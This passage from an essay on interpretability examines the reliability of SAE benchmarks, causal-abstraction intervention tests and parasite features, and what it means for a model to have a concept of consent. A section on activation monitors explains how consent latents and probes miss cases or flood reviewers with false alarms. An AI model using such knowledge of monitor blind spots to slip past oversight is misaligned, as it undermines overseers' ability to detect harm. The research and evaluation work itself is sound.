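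According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), Anton Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs whose dictionary directions could barely move from their random starting points. These SAEs scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

### Can a score choose the right dictionary?

If good scores don't require a trained model or trained directions, we should be careful about using them to choose between dictionaries. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six quality measures from SAEBench, the standard collection of tests for SAEs. (The audit left out the collection's measure of absorption, which is meant to diagnose one particular fault.)

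One part of the audit used artificial activations built from 16,384 known features. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on them, each with 4,096 latents, and built a perfect dictionary from the 4,096 most common features and their exact strengths. A good measure should rank this dictionary first. Spurious correlation removal, which tests whether deleting latents can remove a bias from a classifier, ranked it below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. When the test deleted 500 latents instead of the usual 10, SAEs whose directions were closer to the true ones tended to score lower, with a rank correlation of −0.64.

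Another measure, targeted probe perturbation, tests whether deleting latents damages a classifier for one category without affecting similar categories. At its usual setting, its scores barely correlated with how close the directions were to the true ones. On a real model, when the tests deleted 500 latents, scores on both measures fell during training, which would suggest that training made the SAEs worse. Chanin recommends not using either measure.

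Sparse probing, which tests how well a classifier can recognise a known property from a few latents, did better. But almost every SAE scored above 99% at recognising single features that a dictionary of its size should cover, even though the average similarity between learned and true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. The most reliable measure was a version of sparse probing with 113 datasets instead of five. On a real model, it could distinguish SAEs with very different designs but could not reliably distinguish four variants of the same design. On several other measures, the best of these four variants was different for each of three training seeds.

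Reconstruction error was much less noisy, but it can't identify the right dictionary either. Absorption leaves it unchanged in the labrador example, and allowing more active latents generally reduces it whether or not the new description is more faithful.

The sparsity level is an especially important choice. In *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), Chanin and Adrià Garriga-Alonso argue that an SAE learns incorrect features when this level is set incorrectly. Peng and colleagues credit Chanin's work with finding that a badly chosen level makes the learned directions overlap, and with suggesting that analysts could tune it by looking for nearly perpendicular directions. This would work in the labrador example, where the correct directions are perpendicular and the absorbed ones are at 45 degrees.

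But the test assumes that the model's own directions are nearly perpendicular, and a model might well represent dogs and labradors in similar directions. If "dog" and "dog minus animal" work equally well, choosing the one closer to perpendicular to "animal" is only a convention.

The best level of sparsity may also vary within a model. In Chanin and colleagues' study of first letters, the SAEs with the cleanest latents had about 25 to 50 latents active per token in the first half of Gemma 2 2B, and about 50 to 100 in the second half. The best number also varied by letter. Latents in sparser SAEs tended to miss many cases, while those in less sparse SAEs had more false alarms.

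Even a complete list of true features wouldn't always settle which imperfect dictionary to choose. With the artificial data, Chanin could measure how closely the learned directions matched the true ones and how accurately the latents fired when the true features were present. As more latents were allowed to be active, the directions still matched closely, but for most designs the firing accuracy peaked and then declined. A realist could say that the true features are the same whichever measure we use, but would still have to decide which kind of mistake matters more.

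## Whether interventions single out the model's own variables

Good scores and agreement between dictionaries don't show that a model uses the variables its dictionaries describe. Some realists identify the privileged variables with the quantities that later layers use. For them, the natural next step is to intervene by changing something inside the model and seeing how its output changes.

### Editing a direction

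In the simplest kind of intervention, a researcher edits an activation h along a direction v of length one. The reading h · v measures how far the activation extends in that direction. The researcher can remove this component or add to it:

h − (h · v)v  or  h + αv

where α is the strength of the addition. The model then finishes its computation with the edited activation.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use refusal to explain what different kinds of evidence support. If a layer's activations predict whether a model will refuse a request, a researcher can decode refusal from that layer, but the model might not use this information. Something in an earlier layer could affect both the activations and the refusal by separate routes. If editing the activations changes how often the model refuses, the edit affects refusal,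 at least on the prompts tested. But this doesn't show that the edited direction is *the* refusal variable, since it might mix refusal with other things. It is harder still to show that a certain edit would have stopped a particular jailbreak, because this depends on what we assume would have stayed the same.

Joshi and colleagues rated 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and judged that about half of the claims could be read as stronger than the evidence supports. That judgment depends on how one reads verbs like "encodes", so it is better evidence of loose wording than of wrong results.

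What an intervention shows also depends on the choice of edit. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, gave a small language model multiple-choice questions about capital cities and selected 12 neurons that affected its answers. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while setting 12 random neurons to zero changed almost nothing. Replacing the selected neurons' values with those from *other* capital questions also changed almost nothing, because the values were nearly the same for every question. The model apparently depends on the signal being present, but the signal doesn't help it distinguish Paris from Stockholm, so the effect of setting the neurons to zero isn't good evidence that they carry information about capitals.

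### Swapping values between inputs

An *interchange intervention* uses only values the model itself computes. The researcher runs the model on two inputs, called the base and the source, copies an internal value from the source run into the base run, and lets the base run continue. A high-level account of what the value stands for predicts the resulting output.

The theory of causal abstraction turns this test into a definition of what it is for a network to carry out an algorithm. The following example simplifies one from Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. A network receives four inputs, each 0 or 1, and has to answer "yes" if the first pair and the second pair both match or both differ. The right answer is "yes" for 1, 0, 0, 1 and "no" for 1, 1, 0, 1. The network has four neurons:

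h1 = max(0, x1 − x2)  h2 = max(0, x2 − x1)

h3 = max(0, x3 − x4)  h4 = max(0, x4 − x3)

It then computes y = |(h1 + h2) − (h3 + h4)| and answers "yes" if y is 0.

According to the high-level account, the network checks whether the first pair matches, checks whether the second pair matches, and compares the results. The neurons h1 and h2 together carry the result of the first check, which is "match" if both are 0. To test this, we copy h1 and h2 from one run into another:

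| Run | Inputs | h1, h2 | h3, h4 | y | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 | No |
| Source | 1, 0, 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 1 | No |
| Base with the source's h1 and h2 | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 | Yes |

The account passes. After the swap, both checks give "differ", so the answer should be "yes", even though the network answers "no" to each input on its own.

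The swap shows that h1 and h2 don't store the first input. This input is 1 in both runs, so the swap would change nothing if they stored it, but it does have an effect. h1 also doesn't carry the first check by itself. If the base is 0, 1, 0, 1 and we copy only h1 from the source, then h1 and h2 are both 1, y is 1 and the answer changes to "no". It should have stayed "yes", because the first pair differs in both runs.

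An account is a causal abstraction of a network if, for every intervention it covers,

translation of (network after the intervention) = account after the translated intervention

The translation can leave out detail. For example, it turns both (1, 0) and (0, 1) into "differ". *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that an account can't distinguish values with the same translation. Another account records only whether the first pair matches and works out the rest in one step. It also passes every test, and the network's own equations trivially do too. These accounts differ only in how much detail they leave out, so a realist can accept all of them.

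Trained networks are rarely this tidy. Geiger and colleagues describe one, trained on a version of this task, in which no group of neurons passed the test. After the activation space was rotated, some of the new coordinates did pass. The rotation was found with *distributed alignment search*, which adjusts it to maximize the interchange accuracy, the share of swaps that have the predicted effect.

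### Rival accounts of one network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for competing accounts of the same network. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true. XOR can be computed in several ways. One is to check that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true. Another is to check for "the first but not the second" and for "the second but not the first", and accept either. The network was small enough that they could try every circuit and a very large number of interpretations.

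They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly without the rest of the network. The circuits had an average of about 536 interpretations each, or 45,543 in total, in which every neuron was a logic gate that fitted its activations. They also took two algorithms for XOR and searched for groups of neurons that passed every interchange test. They found 159 perfect mappings, including some for each algorithm.

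The 159 mappings are a bigger problem for realists than the 45,543 interpretations, which had to fit the activations but not pass interchange tests. Some of the 159 may be compatible. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations, but a network might pass a value from one layer to the next. Realists would find it harder to explain why two algorithms with different intermediate steps both passed. They would have to say that the network computes the steps of both, or that the test is too lenient.

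As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700, and fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one such mapping. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number, although the trend was no longer significant beyond four gates. This gives realists some hope, since a language model is trained on many tasks and may have less room for alternative mappings. But nobody can check this by counting the mappings, because an exhaustive search of a large network is infeasible.

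Researchers can search exhaustively if they consider only larger components. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this for attention heads, which move information between tokens in a language model. The models had to complete sentences like "Anna and Ben went out, and Ben gave a drink to" with "Anna". In each of five models that differed only in their random seed, exactly one pair of the 144 heads was enough to carry the answer. The original GPT-2 small, which has the same architecture, needed three heads.

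So an intervention can single out one set of components once we decide which components to consider and how often the swap must succeed. The required success rate matters, because with a threshold of 95% the five models needed two or three heads, depending on the seed. Engineers built the heads into the model, so we can't learn from this result how to divide an activation into features.

Unique answers seem to be less common for neurons. In another experiment, Yavuz asked three small models two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to Simba and then to Scar. Copying the values of 12 neurons from a question about the first step could make a model prefer "Simba" to "Scar". In 17 of the 28 cases where this worked, two groups with no neurons in common could each change the preferred answer. A realist can reply that the neurons all contribute to one variable, which can be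 changed through either group.

Some of the variation comes from the analysts' choices. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that reasonable changes to an analysis lead to different circuits for the same behaviour, and that these circuits are not functionally interchangeable.

### When the map does the work

Distributed alignment search normally allows only rotations. One reason to allow more flexible *alignment maps* is that rotations could miss variables that a model doesn't represent as directions. An alignment map is an invertible function that is applied to an activation before the swap and inverted afterwards.

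Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that the test becomes empty if we allow every alignment map. For any algorithm and any network that solve the same task, there is a map that makes all the interchange tests succeed. The theorem has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
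- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that produces it.
- The network is large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The assumptions about activations make such a map possible. If each input produces a different activation, a complicated enough map can act as a lookup table. For each combination of base and source inputs, it can select an activation that produces the output the algorithm requires.

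The theorem doesn't show that anyone could find this map, so Sutter and colleagues tried to learn such maps. They used the matching-pairs task, in which each input is a list of four numbers. With rotations, interchange accuracy fell in the network's third layer, which suggested that the intermediate results were no longer easy to find there. Accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer when they used flexible maps, and a flexible map reached over 80% on a network with random weights.

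They repeated the experiment on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, using sentences like the one about Anna and Ben. The algorithm had one intermediate variable, the order in which the names appear. Flexible maps gave perfect accuracy for untrained models of every size. Untrained models can't do the task, so it would be absurd to conclude that they contained the algorithm.

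But the maps did much worse on names they hadn't been trained on, where interchange accuracy was low. Rotations also gave more sensible results. In the largest model, their accuracy roughly followed the model's own and came close to perfect only at the end of training. Sutter and colleagues say this intuitively favours the linear representation hypothesis, but that they can't justify the intuition formally. A test based on rotations already assumes that features are linear, so it can't prove that they are.

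Defenders of real patterns can respond by counting the alignment map as part of the description, so that a huge lookup table would make the description longer. Millhouse similarly objects to an interpretation that does most of the computation itself. Researchers proposed similar complexity penalties for the classifiers that decode information from activations but, as Sutter and colleagues point out, never agreed on how to balance simplicity and accuracy.

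### Linear maps can mislead too

Allowing only linear maps doesn't completely solve the problem. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a linear map can connect two unrelated parts of a model.

Suppose, for example, that an activation has two entries, g and n. The entry g is −1 for a masculine subject and 1 for a feminine one. The model continues with "are" if n is positive and with "is" otherwise. "The man next to the counter" gives (−1, −1) and "The woman next to the counter" gives (1, −1), so the model correctly continues both with "is".

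We now use an invertible linear map to re-describe (g, n) as (g, n − g). The sentence about the man becomes (−1, 0). If we copy the first number from the sentence about the woman, we get (1, 0), which translates back to the activation (1, 1). The model now outputs "are". Only our map makes the gender of the subject appear to control the verb.

The researchers call this a *parasite feature*. They found one for gender and verbs in Pythia 1B, using a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation. They also prove that rotations can produce parasite features, though under stricter conditions. In this case the model's ordinary behaviour exposes the mistake, because it doesn't normally produce "the woman are".

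Their other example is more worrying because the account is plausible. Llama 3.1 8B can add two-digit numbers, and it might have a variable for carrying the one. If so, copying "no carry" from 18 + 11 = 29 into 27 + 64 = 91, which does involve a carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. The researchers learned a map that made such swaps work well, but removing the two dimensions it used only lowered the model's accuracy from 99.1% to 98.8%. The direction that separated sums with a carry from sums without one was also at right angles to the direction that changed the answer. In a genuine case, where the subject's grammatical number controlled the verb, the two directions could align.

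Models can sometimes compensate for a missing part, so the removal test isn't conclusive by itself. Together, the two results make it doubtful that the map found the variable Llama uses for carrying, though Llama may well have one elsewhere. *Parasite Features* also suggests that an SAE could combine unrelated directions like these into one latent, but doesn't test this. Such a latent could be active on the right texts and have the right effect when a researcher increases it, even if the model doesn't normally use it to get from those texts to its answer.

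A realist could look for stronger assumptions that leave only one description. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) proves such a uniqueness theorem. It attributes the differences between runs of SAEs to a training objective that omits one of the theorem's conditions, and proposes a penalty to correct this. Like Peng and colleagues' theorem, this one helps a realist only if real models satisfy its assumptions. Dividing up a model's weights instead of its activations, as in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, doesn't avoid the issue, since one still needs a criterion for the best division.

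### Predicting new cases

Geiger and colleagues accept that a network implements an algorithm whenever some suitable map makes the interventions work, even if the map is strange, but they deny that every true claim of this kind is a good explanation. We usually want to know what a system will do in cases we haven't tried, or after more training, and a contrived map is unlikely to help us predict this.

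For example, suppose a child can say whether two pairs of pictures are alike, as our network did with numbers. If the child compares the pictures within each pair and then compares the results, the child should also succeed with new pictures, such as arrows pointing up and down. If the child fails, the intermediate state we found may represent "same facial expression" but not sameness in general. Geiger and colleagues cite evidence that variables found with linear maps do help predict how language models handle new versions of a task.

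This is a good reason to distrust the maps that failed on new names. But the new cases must be ones for which rival accounts predict different results. The parasite features also worked on prompts the researchers had kept out of training, so a test set of similar prompts didn't expose them. Similarly, as Joshi and colleagues point out, we can't separate sentiment from topic using texts in which the two always change together.

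### What the three views make of the evidence

Interventions can rule out accounts that fit the activations. Suppose the model of coloured shapes also represents their size, but no later layer uses it. A dictionary that includes size describes a real pattern in the activations, and may compress them better than one without it, but changing the size component won't affect the output. On the realist view, size is then not one of the variables the model uses.

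It is much harder to use interventions to choose between six latents, one for each colour and shape, and nine latents, one for each combination. If we replace the colour component of a red circle's activation with that of a blue square's, the result is "blue" plus "circle", which is exactly the activation of an ordinary blue circle. The model will therefore treat it as a blue circle whether its later layers handle colour and shape separately or respond to each of the nine combinations as a whole.

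The swap is more informative if the model has never seen a blue circle. If it still names the right colour and shape, the later layers can probably use the two separately. Intervening on the later layers might also show that they have a neuron for each combination, even though the earlier layer made the activation by adding a colour to a shape. A realist would then have to say whether the variables at this point are the ones that went into the activation or the ones the next layer extracts from it.

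He and colleagues' theory of evidence explains why more experiments won't always help. Suppose we want to establish some claim about how a model works. Let D be the average information per trial that distinguishes the real mechanism from the closest one that would make the claim false, using the best available interventions. If D is 0, no number of trials can establish the claim. Otherwise, an experiment that is sure to establish it needs on average at least

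log(1/α)/D

trials, where α is the acceptable probability of error. With a 5% chance of error and D = 0.01, this is about 300 trials. He and colleagues established 220 of 223 claims about circuits in language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, so many questions about mechanisms do have answers that researchers can find.

But the six-feature and nine-feature dictionaries for the coloured shapes describe the same activations in the same network, not two possible mechanisms, so both imply the same result for any edit to an activation. A realist needs a further reason to call one of them correct, such as that it lets us change the colour by changing fewer latents. That may be a good reason to use it, but a defender of real patterns would say the same. A realist could instead claim only that the privileged facts are those on which all the successful accounts agree. This is defensible, but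 it means giving up the idea of a single correct list of features.

The real-patterns view fits these results quite easily. An account that passes interchange tests can be used to predict what would happen if things were different, which makes it a better pattern than one that only fits recorded activations. Accounts with different amounts of detail can all pass, and Williams and colleagues see causal abstraction as a formal way of letting them serve different purposes. Its defenders have more difficulty saying how much complexity in the map is too much, which they need to do before they can dismiss the algorithms found in untrained models.

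Deflationists can accept all the causal findings. Egan's theory proper already includes a vehicle's effects, and someone who wants only prediction and control may not mind that several explanations provide them. Méloux and colleagues mention this pragmatic option. But if a pure operationalist defines a variable as whatever a sufficiently flexible alignment search finds, they have to say that an untrained language model has a variable for the order of the names. To avoid this, the operationalist could require simpler maps or success on new names, but would then need to explain why these requirements make the definition better without saying that they bring us closer to what the model is really doing.

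## What it means to say that a model has the concept of consent

Suppose a company tells a regulator that its language model has the concept of consent. The company might mean that the model handles questions about consent competently. It might mean that a researcher has found a latent active on texts about consent. Or it might mean that the model has one internal variable for consent, which engineers can watch or adjust. Each claim needs its own evidence, and the dispute about the nature of features matters most for the claim about a single variable.

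### An ability, a latent and exactly one latent

Someone who has the concept of consent can sort cases, draw inferences from them and act on the result. They can recognize that a patient who rolls up her sleeve for an injection has consented, even if she never uses the word, and that a man who signs a consent form at gunpoint has not. They can also infer that agreeing to one operation isn't agreeing to another. An assistant with the concept should ask before it forwards a user's medical records. A model can have some of these abilities without the others, so it could answer exam questions about consent perfectly and still forward the records without asking.

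We can test for these abilities without looking inside the model. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) compared eight language models with people on cases in which someone agrees to something because of a lie. A *material* lie is about something that would have changed the person's decision, as when someone agrees to a date with a married man who says he is single. An *essential* lie is about the nature of what the person is agreeing to, as when someone signs a petition that they believe is a guest book. People see more consent when the lie is material, even though they think material lies matter more to the victim. Seven of the eight models showed the same pattern, contrary to legal doctrine. If each model had been equally likely to show this pattern or its opposite, at least seven would have shown it about 3.5% of the time. That calculation treats the models as independent, which overstates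 the strength of the evidence because they probably learned from much the same text.

So these models seem to have some grasp of consent, and on this point their grasp is more like an ordinary person's than a lawyer's. Researchers could learn this without finding a latent.

A latent can also exist without the ability. Even untrained networks have latents for particular words, and a latent for the word "consent" would not help with the example of the patient's sleeve. The claim that a model has exactly one consent latent is stronger still, and it is incomplete until we say which dictionary we mean. These claims are easy to confuse. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* page describes a feature as "a detector that lights up whenever the AI recognizes a specific concept". This picture helps newcomers, but it suggests that every concept the model has comes with its own detector.

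### Do concepts require features?

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that concepts and features are closely connected. They think understanding consists in grasping connections, and they distinguish three kinds of understanding. A model with *conceptual* understanding connects different appearances of the same thing. A model that also connects these things with each other can keep track of facts, and one that finds the rule behind many facts understands a principle. On their account, conceptual understanding emerges when a model forms a feature, in the form of a direction, that unites varied descriptions of one thing.

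Beckmann and Queloz's main example is the Golden Gate Bridge latent in Claude 3 Sonnet. It is active on descriptions of the bridge in several languages and on pictures of it, so it is *sensitive* to the bridge. A latent for bridges in general would be too, so researchers also checked that it is *specific*, meaning that only the Golden Gate Bridge produces its strongest activity. Beckmann and Queloz add that on some theories a feature must also play a causal role in the model's behaviour and help explain why the model succeeds at its task. Finally, there must be a difference between applying the concept correctly and incorrectly. They think training can provide this difference by giving internal states a function.

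As evidence of the causal role, they cite an experiment in which researchers fixed the latent at ten times its normal maximum. When a user asked about its physical form, Claude replied that it *was* the Golden Gate Bridge. This is limited evidence, because it shows only that the direction can change what the model writes at a strength that never occurs in normal use. To find out whether the model relies on the latent when it answers ordinary questions about the bridge, researchers would also have to remove it and see whether the answers get worse.

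The tests are harder to apply to consent. Almost everyone agrees on which texts are about the Golden Gate Bridge, so researchers can easily check whether a latent is specific to it. To check a consent latent, they first have to decide whether someone who ignores a cookie banner has consented, and a doctor, a judge and a teenager may disagree about that. Whether the latent passes the test could depend on which answer the researchers choose.

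If a latent passes all of these tests, that is good evidence that the model has something like the concept, but the model may have more than one such latent. For example, separate latents for consent to medical treatment, to sex and to the use of personal data could each pass the tests for its own narrower concept.

It is also doubtful that a model *needs* a feature to have a concept. It might sort cases of consent correctly through many small mechanisms, so that its knowledge is tacit. Beckmann and Queloz themselves emphasise that language models use varied mechanisms in parallel, more so than people do. They also acknowledge doubts about whether SAEs find a model's features. Their argument requires the model to have directions that unify cases, but it doesn't require any particular dictionary to list them. The argument works best as an account of one good way to have a concept.

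One of their arguments suggests why a model might learn one general variable for consent, several specific to particular settings, or both. A model learns a distinction only if it helps to predict the next token. In a cookie notice, knowing that the topic is data use may be enough to predict what comes next, and a general idea of consent may add very little. But the general idea could help with an argument about whether somebody had the right to do something, whatever the setting. What the model learns depends on how often each kind of variable helps in its training text, and nobody can tell this from the meaning of the word.

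### Consent latents in public dictionaries

Neuronpedia, a website that publishes latents with labels written by language models, lists many that seem to be about consent. One belongs to a dictionary of 16,384 latents for layer 20 of Google's Gemma 2 9B. GPT-4o mini described it as consent and ethics in research studies. A second language model described it as words followed by commas, "as" or auxiliary verbs, and a third listed five words, including "often" and "obtained". The latent is active on about one token in 127, which seems far too often for a latent about research ethics.

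Neuronpedia also lists the words that each latent's direction most strongly promotes in the model's output. For another latent in the same dictionary, with a label about informed consent in studies, these include "explain" and "informing". A dictionary eight times as wide for the same layer has a latent for user consent and privacy policies, and its listed words include "privacy" and "GDPR", the EU's data protection law.

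The label and the effect don't always match so well. GPT-4o mini labelled a latent in the smaller Gemma 2 2B as the concept of "consent" in law and health. But the ten tokens the latent promotes most, as listed on Neuronpedia, are variants of "cons" and "kons" plus "Constellation" and "consum", and "consent" is not among them. These lists leave out effects that pass through later layers, so the latent may still have some effect related to consent, but it may equally be a latent for words that begin with "cons".

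Labels can also give the wrong idea of how general a latent is. Neuronpedia reports that a layer 22 latent in Llama 3.1 8B, labeled "consent in various contexts", is active on 0.029% of tokens. It reports that a layer 25 latent, whose label mentions only informed consent in medical contexts, is active on 0.132%, more than four times as often. The layers differ, so this isn't a strict comparison, but a reader who had seen only the labels would have expected the opposite.

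These pages show that published dictionaries have a variety of consent latents. They don't show that one latent split into several, because most of the latents come from different models or layers. They also don't show what share of consent passages each latent activates on. The rest of the argument therefore needs an invented example.

### An invented test with 1,000 passages

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 passages, 100 involve consent. Of these, 30 are about medical treatment, 20 about sex, 20 about the use of personal data and 30 about other things, such as lending a car or appearing in a photograph. A researcher runs the passages through a model and applies two dictionaries trained on the same layer. The narrow dictionary has a single consent latent, while the wide one has separate latents for medical, sexual and data consent, and a broad latent labelled "consent".

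*Precision* is the share of a latent's alarms that are correct, and *recall* is the share of consent passages on which it fires. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Latent | Consent passages (of 100) | Other passages (of 900) | Precision | Recall | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Narrow dictionary, "consent" | 90 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
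| Wide dictionary, "consent" | 30 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| Wide dictionary, medical consent | 30 | 5 | 0.86 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| Wide dictionary, sexual consent | 20 | 5 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Wide dictionary, data-use consent | 20 | 10 | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| Wide dictionary, any of the four | 100 | 20 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.91 |

The broad latent in the wide dictionary has no false positives, but it misses 70 of the 100 passages because the specific latents have absorbed them. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, suggest that a latent with high precision and low recall, or the reverse, probably tracks a narrower category, a broader one or something related. This latent tracks "consent, except to treatment, sex or data use". The four latents together do slightly better than the single latent in the narrow dictionary, so the wide dictionary still has the information but splits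 it across several latents.

The theory of atomic features predicts that if consent is a common enough atom and enough latents can be active at once, the broad latent should return in a still wider dictionary and fire on nearly all the consent passages. Peng and colleagues count an atom's activity as recovered if some latent, with a suitable threshold, has an F1 score above a chosen level for identifying the texts on which the atom is active. At a level of 0.8, the narrow dictionary has recovered "consent" and the wide one hasn't. If the latent in the still wider dictionary fired correctly on 95 passages and wrongly on two, for example, its F1 score would be 0.96.

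If the broad latent never returned, consent might not be an atom, it might be too rare for the widths anyone has tried, or the sparsity level might be wrong. The comparison is also imperfect, because Peng and colleagues' definition refers to the atom's own activity, which nobody can observe, and our test substitutes people's judgments about which passages involve consent. If the model's boundary for consent differs slightly from ours, a latent that matched the atom perfectly would still get an imperfect score.

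### What the claim means on each view

All three views allow that a model can have the concept of consent in the sense that it can sort cases by whether consent was given, draw inferences about consent and act on them. The views differ on whether the model has the concept as an internal variable.

| View | What would make the claim true | What "the" adds | What would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
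| Realist | One of the model's privileged variables is for consent | There is exactly one such variable, whatever method we use | The best descriptions, and the model's later layers, use only separate variables for separate kinds of consent |
| Real patterns | A description of the activations that includes consent is shorter or predicts better, given what we care about | We have picked out one pattern at a chosen level of detail | A simpler description, such as "the word 'consent'", predicts new cases just as well |
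| Deflationary | Some structure has suitable correlations and effects, and "consent" is a useful label for it | We are referring to whatever a stated method returns | The correlations or effects don't hold up on new texts, or another label is more useful |

In the invented example, a realist has to say that at most one of the two dictionaries lists the model's own variables for consent. Those variables might be the narrow latent or the three specific latents. If they are the three specific latents, the model has several concepts of consent, and "the concept of consent" refers to nothing inside it. On the real-patterns view, the narrow latent and the specific latents all describe something real. A deflationist like Egan would accept the counts from the test as facts and treat the word "consent" as a gloss on them.

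An experiment could partly test the realist's version. Researchers could take pairs of medical texts that differ only in whether the patient agreed, and find the average difference between the model's activations on them. They could then add this difference to the model's activations on a text in which a user refuses to share personal data, and ask the model whether the company may use the data. If the edit changed the answer in other medical texts but not in this one, that would suggest the model uses separate variables for medical consent and consent to data use.

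If the answer changed from "no" to "yes" in both settings, the model would seem to use something that the settings share. But this might be agreement in general, or just a tendency to say yes. The researchers would need more texts to rule these out, such as ones in which a patient agrees that the weather is bad. Even a perfect result wouldn't distinguish "consent" plus "medicine" from a single latent for medical consent, for the same reason that swaps couldn't distinguish the six-latent dictionary for coloured shapes from the nine-latent one.

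A method that starts from a list of concepts can't show that a model has a single concept of consent, as the phrase "the concept of consent" implies. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) takes several foundations of moral judgment from psychology, such as care, fairness and loyalty, and compares the directions of linear probes for them. This is a sensible way to study how a model relates concepts we already have. But a linear probe has one direction by design, so a probe for consent would return one direction whether the model had one variable for consent or five.

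### Monitoring for violations of consent

A company might want to monitor its model's activations and raise an alarm if someone's consent is being violated. A consent latent is an odd choice for this, because it is active when consent is the *topic*. An essay on good consent procedures would activate it, while "The surgeon decided to take out the other kidney as well" might not. A latent for the absence of consent would be closer to what the company needs. Neuronpedia has one at layer 9 of Gemma 2 9B for lack of consent or permission in relationships, but that covers only one kind of violation.

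Suppose the company nevertheless wants to find every passage that involves consent, so that a person can review it. The broad latent in the wide dictionary is a poor monitor for this because it misses 70% of them. An alarm that responds to any of the four latents catches them all in the test, but it also raises 20 false alarms in 900 passages, a rate that would be a burden if consent were rare. In 100,000 passages of which 100 involve consent, it would raise about 2,220 false alarms, and only about 4% of its alarms would be correct. The broad latent's perfect precision in the test may not hold up either. Zero false alarms in 900 passages is compatible with a true rate of one in 300, and at that rate only about 8% of its alarms in the same 100,000 passages would be correct.

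The company could also train a probe instead of using a dictionary, since it knows which concept it wants to detect and can collect examples. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared these options for 500 concepts, at two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The concepts came from the labels of published latents, and GPT-4o mini wrote texts that contained each one. To make the test harder, it also included texts that used related words in a different sense. Each method's score was how often it gave a text with the concept a higher reading than a text without it, so guessing would score 0.5.

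The latents whose labels matched the concepts scored only 0.695. When the researchers instead chose the latent that did best on labelled examples, the score rose to 0.917. A simple direction, the average activation for texts with the concept minus the average for texts without it, scored 0.942. So a suitable latent often existed, but searching by label was a poor way to find it. An audit that relies on such searches could therefore miss it.

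They also found that a classifier that only counted words, without using the model, scored 0.914, about as well as the best available latents. This matters more than the difference between 0.917 and 0.942, because it means the texts were so easy to classify that they couldn't show which methods could recognise the patient's sleeve as a sign of consent.

Other tests also favour direct methods. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), who include the three researchers behind the theory of atomic features, discuss 113 detection tasks in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*. Classifiers trained on an SAE's latents did no better than classifiers trained on the model's activations, even when examples were scarce, some labels were wrong or one class was much larger than the other. This is partly because the SAE loses some information when it computes its latents from the activations.

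Peng, Movva and colleagues argue that these results concern concepts researchers can name in advance, and that SAEs are much more useful when researchers can't. For example, researchers have used SAEs to find which properties of a headline predict how many people click on it. The answer might be a familiar concept, like surprise, that nobody had thought to test. Peng, Movva and colleagues add that SAEs may still do better with known concepts, and that some newer results are more positive.

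For consent, a company could sensibly use a probe to flag cases and a dictionary to study the probe's mistakes. If the probe kept missing cases, the latents active on them might show what they had in common. One latent on Neuronpedia has a label about legal consent or agreement, but another language model labelled it as the stock phrase "unless required by applicable law or agreed to". Someone designing a consent monitor would want to know that the model treats this phrase specially, but probably wouldn't think to look for it.

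### Steering a model towards consent

A developer might instead want to increase a consent latent so that the model takes consent more seriously. Wu and colleagues also tested this kind of steering. A language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the user's instruction and being fluent. They combined the ratings with a harmonic mean, so a zero on any of them made the overall score zero. Steering with latents scored 0.165 on average, while asking the model to include the concept scored 0.894. LoRA, which trains a small number of extra weights, scored 0.615.

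Choosing latents by their performance on labelled examples greatly improved detection but didn't help with steering (0.157). Linear probes were among the best methods for detecting concepts, but scored only 0.098 on steering. The best direction for detecting a concept is often not the best one for steering, so a company that has validated a consent latent as a monitor still has to test it separately for steering.

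Jørgensen and Hansen replied that bad labels had made the latents look worse than they were. They relabelled latents of Gemma 2 9B with the tags that users give to their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. A latent that fired mainly on posts tagged "baseball", for instance, got that label. With these labels, steering scored about as well for several of the sites as LoRA had in *AxBench*, although prompting was still better. When latents tracked a tag, steering with them usually produced text on that topic, even if the researchers hadn't selected them for their effect on the output. It made little difference whether the SAE was very sparse.

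This is good evidence that latents can be effective controls if their labels are right. It is less relevant to a developer who has already chosen consent as the concept, because Jørgensen and Hansen steered with only the 50 best matches between latents and tags that passed their other checks. A tag without a good latent dropped out before the test. Their method therefore shows what we can steer with these latents, whereas the developer wants to know whether one particular concept has a good latent. In the invented wide dictionary, "consent" might well have dropped out.

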